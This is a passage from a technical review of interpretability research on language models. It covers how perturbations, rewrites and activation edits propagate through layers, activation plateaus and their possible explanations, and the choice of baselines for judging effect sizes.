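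*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares paraphrases with scrambled sentences. Paraphrases aligned better than scrambled inputs from somewhere in the early layers onwards. The gap between natural sentences and inputs without normal structure or meaning changed with depth, but how it changed depended on the similarity measure.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested more directly whether models treat words and phrases as units. They left the input unchanged and, at a chosen layer, merged the internal states of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector, for example by averaging them, then let the model continue. If the model had already combined those tokens into a stable unit, merging their states should do little harm. They measured accuracy on tasks such as naming a word from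 its definition, using only examples the model had originally answered correctly.

When Aljaafari and colleagues merged the pieces of single words by averaging them near the input of Llama3-8B, the model lost 25% of its correct answers on the definition task. The loss was 5.9% a quarter of the way through the network and 1.8% at the end. GPT2-large lost 9.2%, 4.9% and 0.1% at the same depths. But Gemma-2B had its largest loss, 31%, three-quarters of the way through. Merging whole phrases sharply reduced accuracy on the synonym and hypernym tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues concluded that these models do not reliably build meaning up from words to phrases at any particular layer.

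This doesn't contradict the BERT results, because a network can respond to phrase boundaries without storing each phrase as a single vector. Merging also shortens the sequence and discards differences between tokens, so a loss of accuracy may partly reflect disruption unrelated to grammar. The merging method mattered a great deal. When merging near the input kept only the last token's state, Llama3-8B lost almost all of its correct answers.

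### Removing one word's contribution

Shuffling changes the whole sentence at once. To find out how much one word contributes to another word's state, researchers often looked at attention weights. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each word. The match between word i's query and word j's key determines the attention weight αᵢⱼ, and the weights for word i sum to 1. The head's output for word i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

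zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A word with a large attention weight can still contribute little, because its contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose that, at the position of "open" in "The shop is not open", a head gives "The" a weight of 0.7 and "not" a weight of 0.2. If the value vectors of "The" and "not" have lengths of 0.1 and 5, their contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 1.0, so "not" contributes about 14 times as much despite its smaller weight.

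Value Zeroing, which Hosein Mohebbi and three co-authors introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoids this problem by removing the content that a word passes on. Let xᵢ be a layer's normal output state for word i, and x′ᵢ its output state when word j's value vector is zero in every head and all queries, keys and attention weights stay the same. Both states include the effect of the layer's feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between them:

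C(i, j) = 1 − cos(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

To continue the example, suppose the state at "open" is (3, 0) before the head adds (0.07, 0) from "The" and (0, 1) from "not". Ignoring the other words and the rest of the layer, the result is (3.07, 1). Removing the contribution of "not" gives (3.07, 0), which is a cosine distance of 0.049 from that result. Removing the contribution of "The" instead gives (3, 1), which is a distance of about 0.00002.

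Deleting "not" from the layer's input would also redistribute its attention weight of 0.2 among the remaining words. Mohebbi's team therefore argued that deletion is an unreliable way to study how a layer mixes words.

### Testing the scores on known cues

Value Zeroing gives a score for every pair of words in a sentence, but no correct scores to compare them with. To validate it, Mohebbi's team used 4,276 examples of grammatical agreement in which they already knew which word should matter, half for fine-tuning and half for testing. In one example, the model has to choose between "do" and "does" to fill the gap in "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne". Only "pictures" determines the answer, so it is the cue word. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards.

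The first test measured what share of each method's total score fell on the cue word. Across all layers, Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other measures of context mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Multiplying the weights by the size of the value vectors improved their results considerably, as the example with "The" and "not" would suggest.

Mohebbi's team then trained probes to predict from each layer whether the missing word should be singular or plural. The probes tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight, with a rank correlation of 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after. For raw attention, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.08. The Value Zeroing correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because BERT has only 12 layers and the probes improved steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth would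 correlate well.

The last test compared the scores with the model's behaviour. The researchers blanked out each word in the input and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation with these drops of 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. These correlations were higher than for any other method they tested, but still low. Part of the disagreement may arise because blanking out a word changes the attention weights, which Value Zeroing is designed to keep fixed.

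Euclidean distance and rank correlation gave the same pattern here as cosine distance. The team suggested that this was because the method compares each word's state only with another version of itself.

Later studies still find attention weights incomplete. *Contribution Weights* (2026) defines a token's contribution by combining its attention weight with the size and direction of its value vector. In a Llama model, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions across all tokens. Excluding the first token raised this to 44.9%.

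Value Zeroing is still in use. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), for example, compares it with other methods. It requires many forward passes, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out, and this is its main practical drawback.

### From moving a state to using a word

A high Value Zeroing score means that word j moved word i's state in one layer, but not that the network uses word j to produce its answer. The word may have contributed information irrelevant to the answer, or other words may carry the same information.

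In the agreement examples, the model chose the right verb form, only one word indicated which form was right, and that word had a high score. It is reasonable to infer that the model used that word, but the inference relies on the design of the sentences as well as on the displacement. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used the same strategy with speech in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. The French words "livre" and "livres" sound alike, so a model that transcribes them has to rely on cues such as the article. Mohebbi and colleagues found that encoder-only models incorporated these cues into their representations, while in encoder-decoder models the decoder mostly did this.

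In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in short Wikipedia biographies. Each biography contained between two and six words that indicated the person's gender, such as a name, "actor" or "he". Any of these cues could have supplied the answer, so the researchers could not say in advance which one a model would rely on. Value Zeroing showed that the first cues contributed most to the state at the pronoun in BERT, and the last cues contributed most in GPT-2.

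Amirzadeh and colleagues stated that these scores do not show whether the model uses the information in its prediction, so they added a second experiment, value patching. They switched every cue in each text to the opposite gender and saved the value vectors from this altered version. They then ran the original text with one word's value vector replaced by its saved counterpart, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Unlike a zero vector, the replacement encodes a specific wrong answer, and the experiment measures a change in the prediction instead of a distance.

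The two methods mostly agreed, except for GPT-2 on texts where the only two cues were the person's first name and surname. The surname came later and contributed more to the state, but replacing the first name changed the prediction more. Amirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that a surname does not indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. GPT-2 may well have used the surname, but apparently not mainly to choose the pronoun.

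### How corrupted text affects different layers

Experiments in 2026 followed changes to the input through more layers and more recent models. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of corruption to 300 passages from Wikipedia. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured output in two ways. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that has to be edited to turn one version into the other. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how poorly the model predicts each next token, so higher values are worse. On clean text, the smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92. With 30% corruption, the results were as follows:

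| Corruption | Output divergence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The two measures rank the corruptions differently. Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens harmed prediction most. Raising the rate of random characters from 30% to 50% increased output divergence to 0.93 but lowered NLL to 6.73.

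The internal measures did not establish a clear ranking of the corruptions. In GPT-2, CKA between clean and corrupted states was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. Chan and colleagues also estimated the states' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. Random tokens raised this dimension most, while random characters and typos lowered it in the early layers.

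Some of these differences arise because tokens no longer line up between the two runs, a problem Alleman and colleagues had solved by undoing the permutation. A typo can make the tokeniser split a word into more pieces, which shifts every later token. Chan and colleagues cut all passages to 128 tokens so that the matrices had the same shape, but the same row could still hold different words in the two runs. They caution that CKA for four of the six corruptions mixes a change in representation with a shift in position. The other two, random tokens and shuffling, keep the number of tokens fixed.

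Their best-controlled comparison used HotFlip, an adversarial method that chooses the most damaging replacement tokens using gradients. For each replacement, they put a random token at the same position in a control text. With 30% of tokens replaced in the smallest GPT-2, NLL was 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with the control. HotFlip also produced lower CKA and a larger rise in intrinsic dimension. It damaged the output more than the control did in all six models, so the effect depends on more than the number and position of the edits.

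### Rewrites that should preserve the answer

A rewrite that keeps the meaning should leave the answer unchanged, but it still moves the internal states, which also encode wording. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that such rewrites strongly changed the geometry of the states, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Both kinds of edit changed the wording, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of meaning.

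*Fisher-IRG* (2026) pairs edits that preserve meaning with edits that change it, matching them so that their Euclidean displacements at a given layer are within 10% of each other. In 24.1% of the pairs for Mistral, the edit that changed the meaning shifted the model's predictions at least twice as much as the other edit, as measured by KL divergence. The largest ratio was 17, and pairs with a ratio of at least 2 occurred in all 32 layers.

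Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined rewrites that change a model's answer. They made 677 pairs of school mathematics problems in which only the characters' names or the format of the numbers differed, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the rewrite. They followed the change through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which next token scores highest. They recorded the first layer at which the top-scoring tokens for the two versions differed.

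| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after changing names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after changing number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| First differing layer, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First differing layer, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier than stable ones on average. In Mistral, the divergence between the decoded predictions was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Individual failures were still not easy to predict. A score based on how often the divergence grew from one layer to the next reached an AUC of at most 0.679, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

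Han and colleagues patched each model one layer at a time, replacing the states at the differing token positions with states from the original problem. This repaired most of the sampled flips in Llama-3 but almost none in Mistral or Qwen. They concluded that failures are localised in Llama-3 and spread across many layers in the other two models.

This account is complicated by another result in the same study: setting the output of a single feed-forward layer to zero restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 Qwen cases, although patching had restored none. Perhaps the model favored the wrong answer so slightly in some of these cases that an unrelated disturbance could reverse it. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its internal analysis is mainly of the position of the answer, so it may miss errors that began earlier in the reasoning.

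### Size, growth and direction

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well displacement predicts failure in larger models. They used 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six rewrites. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly but failed on 8.1% of their rewrites. Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly and failed on 7.2%.

They predicted failures from three numbers. The first is the clean margin, which is how far the right answer led the best wrong one on the original question. The second is the displacement at the start of a short window of layers, and the third is the gain, which is the displacement at the end of the window divided by that at the start. In Qwen, where the window ran from layer 52 to 54, the margin alone gave an AUC of 0.869, and all three numbers together gave 0.953. In Gemma, adding the other two numbers to the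 margin raised the AUC from 0.787 to 0.910.

Some questions had both failed and successful rewrites, so the two could be compared with the question's difficulty held fixed. In Qwen, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of these pairs and the larger gain in 78%. Displacement was therefore informative, but many large displacements did no harm. The advantage over the margin did not carry over to a second set of questions, where the same formula reached 0.926 in Qwen, below the 0.956 of the margin alone.

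Gain and displacement both leave out direction. Let δₐ be the displacement at the start of the window and δ_b the displacement at the end. Hu and colleagues split δ_b into a part along δₐ and a part r at right angles to it:

δ_b = (1 + q)δₐ + r

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ², where ρ = ‖r‖ / ‖δₐ‖

Two rewrites with the same δₐ, q and ρ have the same displacement and gain. But r can point in any direction perpendicular to δₐ, and one direction may favour the right answer while another favours a wrong one. In Qwen, squared gain was 0.44 higher on average for failed rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question, and the perpendicular part contributed 0.38 of that 0.44.

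Hu and colleagues tested whether direction matters causally by editing the state at the last position of the prompt at layer 54 for 72 failed rewrites. Moving this state halfway back towards the state for the original question corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random moves of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random moves at right angles to the correction fixed 1.6%.

Even replacing that state completely corrected only 80.7% of a larger set of 187 failures, because the states at all other positions still came from the rewrite. The harmful direction also depended on context. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues presented rewritten questions with their answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none in all four.

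## Perturbing an internal state directly and finding regions of little response

Hu and colleagues edited an internal state by moving it halfway towards another one. Researchers who instead try many step sizes, from tiny to very large, often find that the downstream response does not grow in proportion to the step. In a trained language model, a state can move a long way with little effect on later layers, until a slightly larger step changes the output sharply. The region of little response around a naturally occurring state is called an activation plateau.

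### Moving a state by a controlled amount

The experiment is activation patching, except that it replaces the prompt's own state with an altered version of that state, usually at the last token position of an early layer. Repeating it with perturbations of many sizes gives a curve of downstream response against perturbation size. Only one position is changed, so later layers can still use the intact states of the earlier tokens.

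The simplest way to perturb an internal state is to add a vector to it, but this changes the state's length as well as its direction. Adding larger multiples of the vector moves the state along a straight path. Far along that path, the state's direction hardly changes, so layers that normalise their input add almost the same vector at every point. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* and used circular paths instead.

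On a circular path, the state rotates and its length stays constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotation of a state a by an angle α towards a direction d as

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. If a is (10, 0) and d is (3, 4), then d⊥ is (0, 4), and a rotation of 30 degrees gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. The Euclidean size of the displacement is 2‖a‖ sin(α/2). In this example it is 5.2 at 30 degrees, 6.8 at 40 degrees and 14.1 at 90 degrees.

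A third option is to move in a straight line from one real state A to another real state B, through the points A + t(B − A) for t from 0 to 1. The points between A and B may not be natural states.

The response is usually measured as the L2 distance at a late layer or the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities with and without the perturbation. To say where a plateau ends, the researcher also has to choose a threshold for the response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest angle at which the response exceeds that threshold.

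### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested a theory that networks correct small errors in their own states. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token passages of web text, took the last position's state between the first and second layers, and perturbed it in random directions. For comparison, they did the same to artificial states drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

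The KL divergence barely changed around real states until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately around the artificial states. By the formula above, a rotation of 40 degrees displaces a state by 68% of its length, so a large displacement at the perturbed layer can have almost no effect on the output.

The difference between real and artificial states also appeared in the L2 distance at a late layer, before the model converts its final state into probabilities. When Heimersheim perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, the difference disappeared. The plateau therefore depends on the layers between the perturbation and the measurement, not on the final conversion to probabilities.

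### Stable regions in other models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues extended the experiment to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They shifted the state after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's in 50 steps, and at each step measured how far the last layer's state had moved from its starting point. They divided each distance by the distance at the end of the path, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

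One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The curve for this pair in Qwen2-0.5B was flat, jumped sharply, and was flat again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two states lie in separate stable regions, where the output hardly changes. But for two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they took as a sign that both states were in the same region.

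The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump. Each curve is divided by its own final value, so a straight line shows that the output changed at an even rate, but the total change could be large or small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models may make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

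They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In models with random weights, the typical curve was nearly straight. It became more step-like during training and was steeper in larger models. The steepening seemed to level off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. A steeper average curve could mean that existing boundaries had sharpened or that the model had developed more regions. Two-dimensional maps of the space between three real states suggested that both had happened. Smooth gradients of output turned into solid patches with sharp edges, and some patches appeared to split.

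Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. The evidence is mixed, because pairs with nearly straight curves consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with very steep curves ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the state at the last position probably still depends heavily on which token is there. But token identity can't be the whole explanation, since "mist" and "dust" are different tokens.

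They saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families.

### How layers build a plateau

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, explain much of how plateaus form. As in Janiak and colleagues' work, the perturbation moves the last token's state from one prompt to another, such as from "The house was big" to "The house was in". Each additional layer between the perturbation and the read-off makes the flat parts flatter and the boundary sharper. For a fixed number of intervening layers, early layers sharpen the curve more than late ones, though late layers also sharpen it. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb at an early layer and read off at the second-to-last.

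The feed-forward layers are necessary for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Freezing a component means replacing its output with its average over all steps of the path, so that it can't respond to the perturbation. The plateaus disappear when the feed-forward outputs are frozen, but freezing the attention outputs has little effect, even though attention weights can also saturate and become insensitive to small changes. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the plateaus mainly to feed-forward layers, based on their own observations in newer models.

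Normalisation is a less likely cause, because a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gives almost the same curves. That version is an ordinary GPT-2 Large trained further to remove its dependence on LayerNorm, so LayerNorm may still contribute to plateaus in the ordinary model. States near a boundary tend to be shorter vectors in the ordinary model, and a fixed displacement turns a shorter vector through a larger angle.

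Each feed-forward layer is most sensitive to small changes, as measured by its Jacobian, near the plateau boundary. More neurons also switch between positive and negative output there per unit of distance the input moves. Neurons' behavior can also vary within a plateau. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of last-layer gating units changed sign on a path that typically crossed only one visible boundary.

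These sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer, so a modest difference within each layer becomes a very large difference across the network. Suppose each of 30 layers multiplies a small displacement by 0.8. The final displacement is then 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001, times the original. If each layer multiplies it by 1.2 instead, the final displacement is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times the original.

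A large displacement could not grow by a factor of 237, because states that move apart soon leave the sensitive region. A second invented example includes this effect. Let 0 be prompt A's state and 1 be prompt B's, and suppose each layer moves a state at position x to 3x² − 2x³. This rule shrinks small differences near 0 and 1 and stretches them in the middle.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers |
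|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

One layer bends the curve only slightly. After six layers, a state that started 30% of the way to B is back at A, while the distance between the two states on either side of the midpoint has grown from 0.10 to 0.84. A real network has thousands of dimensions and a different rule in each layer, but the same compounding can turn a mild nonlinearity into a plateau with a steep edge.

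### Superposition and the need for error correction

This mechanism explains how plateaus form but not why training would produce them. The theory that Heimersheim and Mendel were testing starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, with each feature having its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In one case, the directions of five features formed a pentagon in a plane.

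Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. Suppose only the first feature of the pentagon is active, with strength 1. Reading the state along its two neighbours' directions gives 0.31 for each, and along the other two gives −0.81 for each, although all four of those features are inactive. Interference between any two features can be much smaller in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but many small contributions can add up.

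Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied what happens when a network also computes with such features. They consider features that are either on (1) or off (0), and say that a feature f is represented with interference ε if some direction r satisfies

|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x, where a(x) is the state. A layer that computes new features from slightly wrong inputs produces slightly wrong outputs, and the next layer starts from those. In their basic construction, the error can grow exponentially with depth. If it tripled at every layer, for example, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and the network could no longer tell an inactive feature from an active one.

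They insert a layer after each computing layer to reduce the interference in its output. They prove that a single feed-forward layer of width d can do this for about d¹·⁵ features, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the incoming interference is small enough. This layer returns the same features with the interference divided by a large factor. Alternating the two kinds of layer lets a deep network compute reliably in superposition, but it doubles the network's depth.

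A simple threshold illustrates how such cleaning would create a plateau. Suppose a layer turns any reading below 0.3 into 0 and any reading above 0.7 into 1, and scales readings in between linearly. Moving an inactive feature's reading from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect on later layers, but moving it from 0.25 to 0.75 switches the feature on.

Heimersheim and Mendel use the same reasoning to explain their results. They suppose that a real state contains roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature direction. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine between them is typically about 0.04, so a displacement of 10 units would move a feature's reading by only about 0.4 units. The perturbation adds a little noise to many inactive features, and the network can remove this noise until the readings begin to cross their thresholds.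 An artificial state would presumably not divide as clearly into active and inactive features, and many of its readings might already be close to a threshold.

The theory therefore predicts plateaus, but other theories might too. Hänni and colleagues call the GPT-2 result "weak evidence" of error correction. Their proofs also assume purely feed-forward networks and sparse on-off features, whereas features in real language models may take continuous values or be active much of the time.

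### Other reasons a network might have plateaus

Lawrence Chan, one of the four people who developed the theory, argued in a comment on the GPT-2 report that plateaus would occur even without superposition. A well-trained model gives good answers on ordinary text, and the right answer seldom depends on small variations in the input. Chan gave the example of an exam question preceded by different sets of worked examples. The model's states will differ slightly between the versions, but its answer should stay the same, so training has to make the output insensitive to small changes around real states. Training does not impose this requirement around states that never occur.

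Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether superposition was present. But he replied that Chan had explained why a model should be insensitive, not how it becomes so, and that some form of error correction still seemed necessary. The two positions are compatible, since a network could learn to suppress small disturbances for the reason Chan gives, with or without superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim similarly concede that plateaus could reflect general learned robustness rather than error correction. They add that natural states might lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Later layers might then map a slightly displaced state back onto the surface without treating individual feature directions specially.

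Some experiments find that displaced states return towards normal. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved states to various points in a space of principal components and followed them through later layers. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the average path, but those displaced at layer 0 or at the penultimate layer often did not. This is unsurprising at the penultimate layer, since almost no layers remain to correct the state. The layer 0 result is harder to explain, because the plateaus in GPT-2 Large are flattest for early perturbations. Some of the displacements may have been large enough to move the state off the plateau.

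Finlayson and colleagues found a similar drift in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They measured norm growth, the factor by which a layer multiplies a state's length. Natural states usually grow slightly from layer to layer, while artificial states with matching statistics often shrink at first. After several layers, these artificial states begin to grow at close to the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as a gradual return to a more natural region.

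Layers may also correct one another without any perturbation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect develops during pretraining, and the feed-forward layers seem mainly responsible for it. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

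They also calculated the Jacobian of a whole layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of its symmetrised form were negative, so the layer opposes small displacements along most of the corresponding directions. Since the original displacement stays in the residual stream, an eigenvalue of −0.2 would shrink it to 0.8 times its size, as in the invented example of 30 layers.

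This reversal between neighbouring layers does not explain plateaus in general. It is absent from GPT-2, where plateaus were first measured in this line of work, and from the Phi models, where Janiak and colleagues reported similar stable regions. It may still contribute to plateaus in Llama.

Heimersheim and Mendel offer the simplest alternative explanation, warning that their result may just mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The immediate response around artificial states might then reflect a peculiarity of those states and not a protective mechanism around real ones. This would explain why the model responds differently around real and artificial states, but not the flatness around real states, which is visible without any comparison. Later results in other model families also make a quirk of GPT-2 unlikely.

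The contrast between natural and artificial states is less simple in newer models. Finlayson and colleagues measured how fast a layer's output changes as its input moves around a circle. In a single layer, natural states and artificial states with matching statistics both sat in regions of slow change. The two kinds differed when the measurement spanned several layers and the circle passed through two states. A region of rapid change separated two natural states, while two artificial states usually shared one region of slow change. Low sensitivity at a point is therefore not enough to identify a natural state, and using plateaus to do so requires further tests.

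### Which observations separate the explanations

The nearly straight curves in untrained models rule out the architecture alone as the cause of plateaus. They do not distinguish between error correction, general robustness and return to a manifold, since a network could learn any of these. The sharpening of boundaries with training and model size does not distinguish between them either, because none of the three explanations gives a figure for how sharp a boundary should be in a model of a given size.

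The role of the feed-forward layers fits the theory of Hänni and colleagues, whose correcting layers are feed-forward. It is at most weak evidence against the alternatives, because a transformer does most of its nonlinear processing of a single position in these layers, so any mechanism that flattens the response within a position would probably use them.

Comparing the output with the original run's output is more informative. A return to the manifold could take a displaced state to any natural state, including one that leads to a different prediction. Within a plateau, the prediction stays close to the original, so the layers must preserve the information that determines it. A return to the average path, as in *Transformer Dynamics*, would not explain this on its own.

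The nearly straight curves for similar prompts suggest that the network does not suppress every small change. They are consistent with natural states varying smoothly along a manifold and the network correcting only movements away from it. They are also consistent with general robustness, since a good model's output should change gradually when the appropriate prediction does. Strictly on-off features would more naturally produce a step, but the theory uses such features as a simplification, so the straight curves do not refute error correction.

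None of these experiments tests superposition itself, because none varied how many features a network has to fit into its dimensions. But if a network corrects errors in superposition, a plateau should end sooner along a single feature's direction than along a mixture of several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found this pattern for candidate feature directions in six models, although they consider it broadly consistent with a return to a manifold too.

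## Deciding whether a displacement is large

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that plateaus end sooner along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of them. Every statement about the size of a displacement, or of its effect, involves a comparison like this, and changing the comparison can reverse the finding.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out the sentences that gave one coordinate of BERT's final state its highest values. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets of sentences, 82% of the sets selected with random directions instead of coordinates, and only 14% of randomly chosen sets. The comparison with randomly chosen sets alone would have suggested that the coordinates stood for concepts.

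### What each baseline rules out

Five kinds of baseline are common in this work:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What an effect above the baseline rules out |
|---|---|---|
| States for unrelated inputs | Network, layer and position | The displacement is small beside ordinary variation |
| An untrained network | Architecture and inputs | The architecture alone produces the effect |
| Random directions of equal length | Original state and size of the perturbation | Any perturbation of this size would do the same |
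| Random directions with the covariance of real states | Also the directions in which states tend to vary | The effect arises only because states vary a lot in that direction |
| Directions fitted to shuffled data | Data and fitting procedure | The procedure would find such a direction whatever the labels were |

The distance between the representations of unrelated inputs gives a scale for judging displacements, as √2 did for Alleman and colleagues. The other baselines test particular explanations and can fail in different ways.

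The argument for testing untrained networks draws on a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its principal components correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. Effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with.

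*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, uses a stricter version of this baseline. It compares each network with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of the comparison networks' results. The networks trained on other equations help rule out the possibility that any training would have produced the result.

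An untrained network can also differ from a trained one in irrelevant ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses random directions in the trained network, rather than an untrained network, as the baseline for a gradient-based measurement, because gradients at random weights are orders of magnitude larger.

Comparing a displacement with random ones of the same length tests whether size alone explains its effect. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) did this with Evo 2, a language model for DNA, after finding that a small numerical difference early in the network made it fail. Adding that difference to the residual stream gave a loss of 1.25, while five random perturbations with the same length at each token all gave about 0.50, so size alone did not explain the failure. The experiment did not show whether the cause was the difference's direction, its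 pattern across coordinates or its correlation between tokens.

Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a researcher may instead draw random directions with the same covariance as the states. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that this baseline can fail when a few coordinates dominate the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, so almost all the random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.995, which a real direction could hardly exceed. In OLMo-3, where the largest coordinate held 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

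Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise each coordinate first. Another remedy is to use a positive control, a case where the effect should be present. At one token position in OLMo-3, directions already known to relate to morality overlapped with the "moral" subspace by only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low overlap at that position therefore could not show that some other direction was unrelated to morality.

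Even when a direction has a larger effect than a covariance-matched random direction, most of that effect may come from the fitting procedure. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that encoded the hint, and tested whether that direction affected the model when it explained its answer. In the strongest case, the direction had a larger effect than a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

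Shuffling can also make a baseline too easy or too hard to beat. The quantities in *PhysSAE* vary smoothly over space, and shuffling them across positions destroys that smoothness, so they all passed the test easily. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes how a baseline can be too hard to beat. It builds a comparison direction by randomly flipping the signs of the differences that make up the original direction, but the result can still point partly the same way.

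### The dispute over sparse-autoencoder errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate another network's internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The approximation, SAE(x), never exactly matches x. If the dictionary captures what the original network uses, replacing x with SAE(x) should hardly change that network's output.

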